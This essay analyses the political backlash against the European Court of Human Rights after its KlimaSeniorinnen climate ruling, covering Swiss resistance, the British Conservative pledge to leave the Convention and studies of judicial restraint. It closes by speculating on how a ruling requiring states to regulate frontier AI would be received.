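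Migration was already the Conservatives' main grievance against the Strasbourg court. In June 2022 the court issued an interim measure that stopped the first flight meant to take asylum seekers from Britain to Rwanda. A few days before the climate judgment in April 2024, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak told *The Sun* that controlling illegal migration was more important than belonging to a foreign court. Parliament passed a law declaring Rwanda safe later that month. Labour won the election in July 2024, dropped the Rwanda plan and said Britain would stay in the Convention.

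### The Conservative pledge to leave

In June 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, asked David Wolfson, her party's shadow attorney general, to find out whether a British government could carry out certain policies while the country remained in the Convention. She set five tests. A government should be able to:

1. deport foreign criminals and people who had entered illegally;
2. protect former soldiers from repeated legal action over their service;
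3. give British citizens priority for social housing and other scarce public services;
4. make sure that sentencing and the policing of protest followed Parliament's intentions;
5. stop endless legal challenges from holding back economic growth.

Wolfson's advice appeared in October 2025, and Badenoch then promised that a Conservative government would leave the Convention. In his summary, Wolfson listed the policies that he thought could feasibly be achieved only by leaving. They concerned borders, veterans, prison sentences, disruptive protests, and foreigners' access to benefits and social housing, but not climate. Climate policy comes closest to the fifth test, since campaigners may use rights arguments against an airport or an oil field. However, British courts decide most such challenges under planning and environmental law, which would remain in force after withdrawal.

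Climate change was therefore a supporting argument at most. If the Strasbourg Court had rejected the Swiss women's case, the Conservatives would very probably still have promised to leave the European Convention on Human Rights, since migration came first among their tests and Reform UK, their rival on the right, already wanted to leave. Without the dispute over migration, it is hard to imagine a ruling against Switzerland leading a major British party to promise withdrawal from a treaty it had long supported.

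*KlimaSeniorinnen* may become more important to the Conservatives later. In the same week of October 2025, Badenoch promised to repeal the Climate Change Act 2008, whose framework helped the government defeat *Plan B Earth*. If a government repealed the Act without replacing it while the UK was still in the Convention, it would be open to much the same complaint as Switzerland. Conservatives would then have their own reason to object to the judgment, which they criticised in 2024 mostly on another country's behalf.

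A month after the Conservative pledge, the UK Human Rights Blog argued that this was a bad time for any Council of Europe institution to be "indulging in judicial micromanagement of climate policy", because several countries were under pressure to leave. "Micromanagement" is a strange word for a judgment that prescribed no measures. The blog also repeated the inaccurate complaint that the Court had failed to recognise Switzerland's margin of appreciation, which the Court discussed at length.

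The blog was more persuasive about enforcement. The Committee mostly relies on monitoring and persuasion, so compliance depends on domestic politics. The blog noted that nearly half of the Court's leading judgments remain unimplemented after several years. Switzerland's slowness is therefore fairly normal, and a critic who attributes it to overreach must explain why governments are just as slow to carry out judgments that nobody calls overreach.

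### Nine governments, and then a declaration

On 22 May 2025 nine governments, led by Italy and Denmark, published an open letter about the Strasbourg Court. The other signatories were Austria, Belgium, Czechia, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland. They asked whether the Court had extended the Convention too far in migration cases, and wanted more freedom to expel foreigners who commit crimes. The letter did not discuss climate change, and neither Switzerland nor the United Kingdom signed it. Denmark has one of Europe's most ambitious climate laws, so a government can want the Court to intervene less on migration without objecting to climate duties. Alain Berset, the Council of Europe's secretary general and a former president of Switzerland, replied that debate was healthy but nobody should politicise the Court.

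The campaign widened in December 2025, when 27 states, this time including the United Kingdom, signed a joint statement on migration and the Convention at a ministerial meeting. The British government had decided to stay in the treaty but seek a narrower reading of Article 8 and of the ban on inhuman treatment in deportation cases. Ministers at the meeting also commissioned the political declaration that the Council of Europe planned for its May 2026 session in Chișinău, Moldova. The declaration was also to address migration, particularly irregular arrivals and foreigners convicted of serious offences.

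A political declaration cannot amend the Convention, but judges may pay attention to one. A 2012 declaration in Brighton called for more emphasis on subsidiarity. Protocol No. 15 followed, and the Court began to refer to the principle more often. Climate claimants have some reason to fear a similar effect, because many deportation cases and the successful climate-policy claims in KlimaSeniorinnen depend on Article 8. If judges widen the margin of appreciation under that article in migration cases, government lawyers will quote the new language in climate cases too.

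Heri and her co-authors, whom the UK Human Rights Blog quotes, thought the link ran through the Committee instead. They read the Swiss resistance and the letter on migration as a signal that the Council of Europe's institutions should expect retaliation if they pushed too far. This is plausible and would help explain the mild decision of September 2025. But the Committee also had the simpler reason that it could not calculate a carbon budget, and its published decisions do not show which reason mattered more.

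### Does backlash justify restraint?

Critics who cite the reaction to KlimaSeniorinnen often mix a claim of principle with a claim of prudence. The claim of principle is that the Court had no right to decide Switzerland's climate duties. If that is correct, the judgment would have been wrong even if every Swiss voter had approved of it. The prudential claim is that the Court should have held back to preserve its authority. This assumes that the Court could lawfully have decided the case, because otherwise it would have needed no strategic reason to hold back.

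Jositsch made both claims, but the Swiss parliament's declarations only weakly support either. A parliamentary majority can show that a judgment is unpopular with politicians, but not that it misreads the Convention. If a hostile vote counted as proof of overreach, governments could limit the Court's powers just by objecting to its judgments.

The prudential argument for judicial restraint still deserves respect, because a weaker Court would hurt people whose cases have nothing to do with climate change. For example, someone beaten by police in custody may need a Strasbourg judgment to get an investigation. But justifying restraint on this ground requires evidence that rulings like KlimaSeniorinnen reduce support for the Court, and that greater restraint would have kept that support.

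The best evidence on public opinion comes from survey experiments in Denmark, France, Poland, Spain and the United Kingdom, reported in *Sovereignty, Substance, and Public Support for European Courts' Human Rights Rulings* (Madsen, Mayoral, Strezhnev and Voeten, 2022). Respondents read about invented cases involving a foreigner facing extradition, a person fined for burning Qurans, and a homeowner facing eviction. The experiments varied who won and whether the European court agreed with the national court or overruled it, making it possible to separate dislike of a result from dislike of foreign judges.

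The result of the case clearly affected whether people wanted their government to implement the ruling, but whether the European court had overruled a national one mattered very little. Even nationalists did not mind a European court's decision when they agreed with the outcome. This evidence suggests that people who complain about foreign judges often object to what the judges decided, and that a Court that deferred more would gain little unless it also reached results they liked.

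The experiments are limited evidence here because none of the cases concerned climate change or an order to legislate. All the cases had an individual applicant, whereas a climate judgment may affect what everyone pays for heating. The experiments also measured the opinions of ordinary people, while the resistance in Switzerland came first from parliament. Politicians may care about sovereignty more than voters do, because the power at stake is partly their own.

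Research suggests that the judges notice criticism. Stiansen and Voeten, in *Backlash and Judicial Restraint* (2020), found that the Strasbourg Court had become more restrained towards established democracies, several of which had attacked it. Helfer and Voeten, in *Walking Back Human Rights in Europe?* (2020), read all the separate opinions of Grand Chamber judges from 1999 to 2018. They found that accusations that colleagues had quietly narrowed earlier rulings in the state's favour became significantly more common in the later years. Dissenters may exaggerate, but they know the Court's case law and have seen how their colleagues reached the decision.

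These studies show that pressure on the Court can work, but not that giving in to it protects the Court. The longest British dispute with Strasbourg before the current one was over prisoners' right to vote. In *Hirst v. the United Kingdom (No. 2)* (2005), the Grand Chamber ruled that the United Kingdom could not deny the vote to all convicted prisoners. In February 2011 the House of Commons voted by 234 to 22 to keep the ban. The next year, in a case against Italy, the Court confirmed its ruling in principle but gave states more freedom over how to restrict prisoners' votes. The British government eventually let a small number of prisoners on temporary release vote, and the Committee of Ministers closed the case in 2018.

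In that dispute the Court softened its position and the Committee settled for very little, much as a prudent adviser would have recommended. Seven years later one of the two traditional governing parties promised to leave anyway, mainly because of migration. Britain might have left sooner without those concessions, but the case at least suggests that restraint on one subject earns little loyalty in a later dispute over another. It also shows governments that they can win concessions by holding out.

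The Strasbourg court's later climate rulings have been cautious, but they don't show whether the hostile vote in Bern influenced the Court, because most of the cases were weak and might have been rejected anyway. Flach's warning that other states would ignore climate judgments is equally hard to check, since none of the 2025 rulings found a violation that a state could have ignored.

*The Limits of Climate Change Litigation* offers a middle course. It argues that the Court can answer much of the criticism by keeping to four limits that its older environmental cases already contain:

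1. Harm must be severe, worse than what most people face, specific to the victim and reasonably close in time.
2. Judges should not adopt a strong version of the precautionary principle.
3. A state that takes appropriate measures but misses its emissions target is not at fault if the failure is not attributable to it.
4. The Court should read duties to achieve a particular substantive result narrowly.

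These are sensible legal reasons for caution, and a judge can apply them without guessing how politicians will react. But they might not calm critics. The article finds KlimaSeniorinnen compatible with all four limits except for its new rules on standing and causation, but the Swiss parliament still condemned the judgment. The third limit would not help Switzerland much either. If Burkard is right that officials had warned parliament its measures would fall short, the state can hardly blame the missed target on bad luck.

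So far, the evidence supports the prudential argument more as an account of how judges behave than of how they should behave. Criticism probably does make the Court more careful, but there is little evidence that a different climate judgment would have spared it much hostility. The Swiss case does not suggest that the Court's authority has collapsed. After two angry declarations, Switzerland paid the costs, filed its reports, answered questions for two years and stayed in the Convention. But it has declined to do most of what the applicants wanted, and the Court's authority has not been enough to change that.

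### Would a judgment on AI provoke more resistance?

No court has yet ruled that a state breaches human rights by leaving frontier AI without binding rules. Any prediction of the political reaction to such a ruling is therefore a guess, though the Swiss and British experience gives some basis for it.

Voters would probably object less to AI rules than they did to climate measures. Unlike the charges that Swiss voters rejected in 2021, rules on testing frontier models would not directly raise household bills, and surveys already suggest support for regulation. If people judge a European court mainly by the outcome, as experiments by Madsen and colleagues suggest, they should not object much to a ruling that gives them rules they want. That would change quickly if a company responded by withdrawing a popular product, because the judgment would then visibly affect millions of people.

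Governments and companies would probably object more to a ruling on AI than to one on climate change. Ministers see AI as a source of growth and military strength, and those who resent legal challenges to a new railway would resent challenges to a data centre or an AI model even more. The United Kingdom would probably resist harder than Switzerland because it hosts a leading developer and has more to lose. Foreign pressure is also more likely than in climate cases. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American technology companies. If the European Court of Human Rights told a European state to regulate those companies, that state might face the same threat.

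Limiting what a court asks for would do less to prevent a political backlash than one might hope. The Swiss parliament objected fiercely to a judgment that imposed no figure or deadline, while maintaining that the country already complied. A modest declaration on AI might well draw the same accusation of activism. But it would be easier for an annoyed government to carry out, since the government could design the law itself and take credit for it.

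Timing might matter most. A government would struggle to defend having no rules if the judgment came after an AI system had helped someone kill people, and its critics in parliament might welcome the ruling. Before any such event, opponents could call the danger speculative and the judges alarmist. The association wants a ruling early enough to prevent deaths, but that is when politicians would be least likely to listen to a court.
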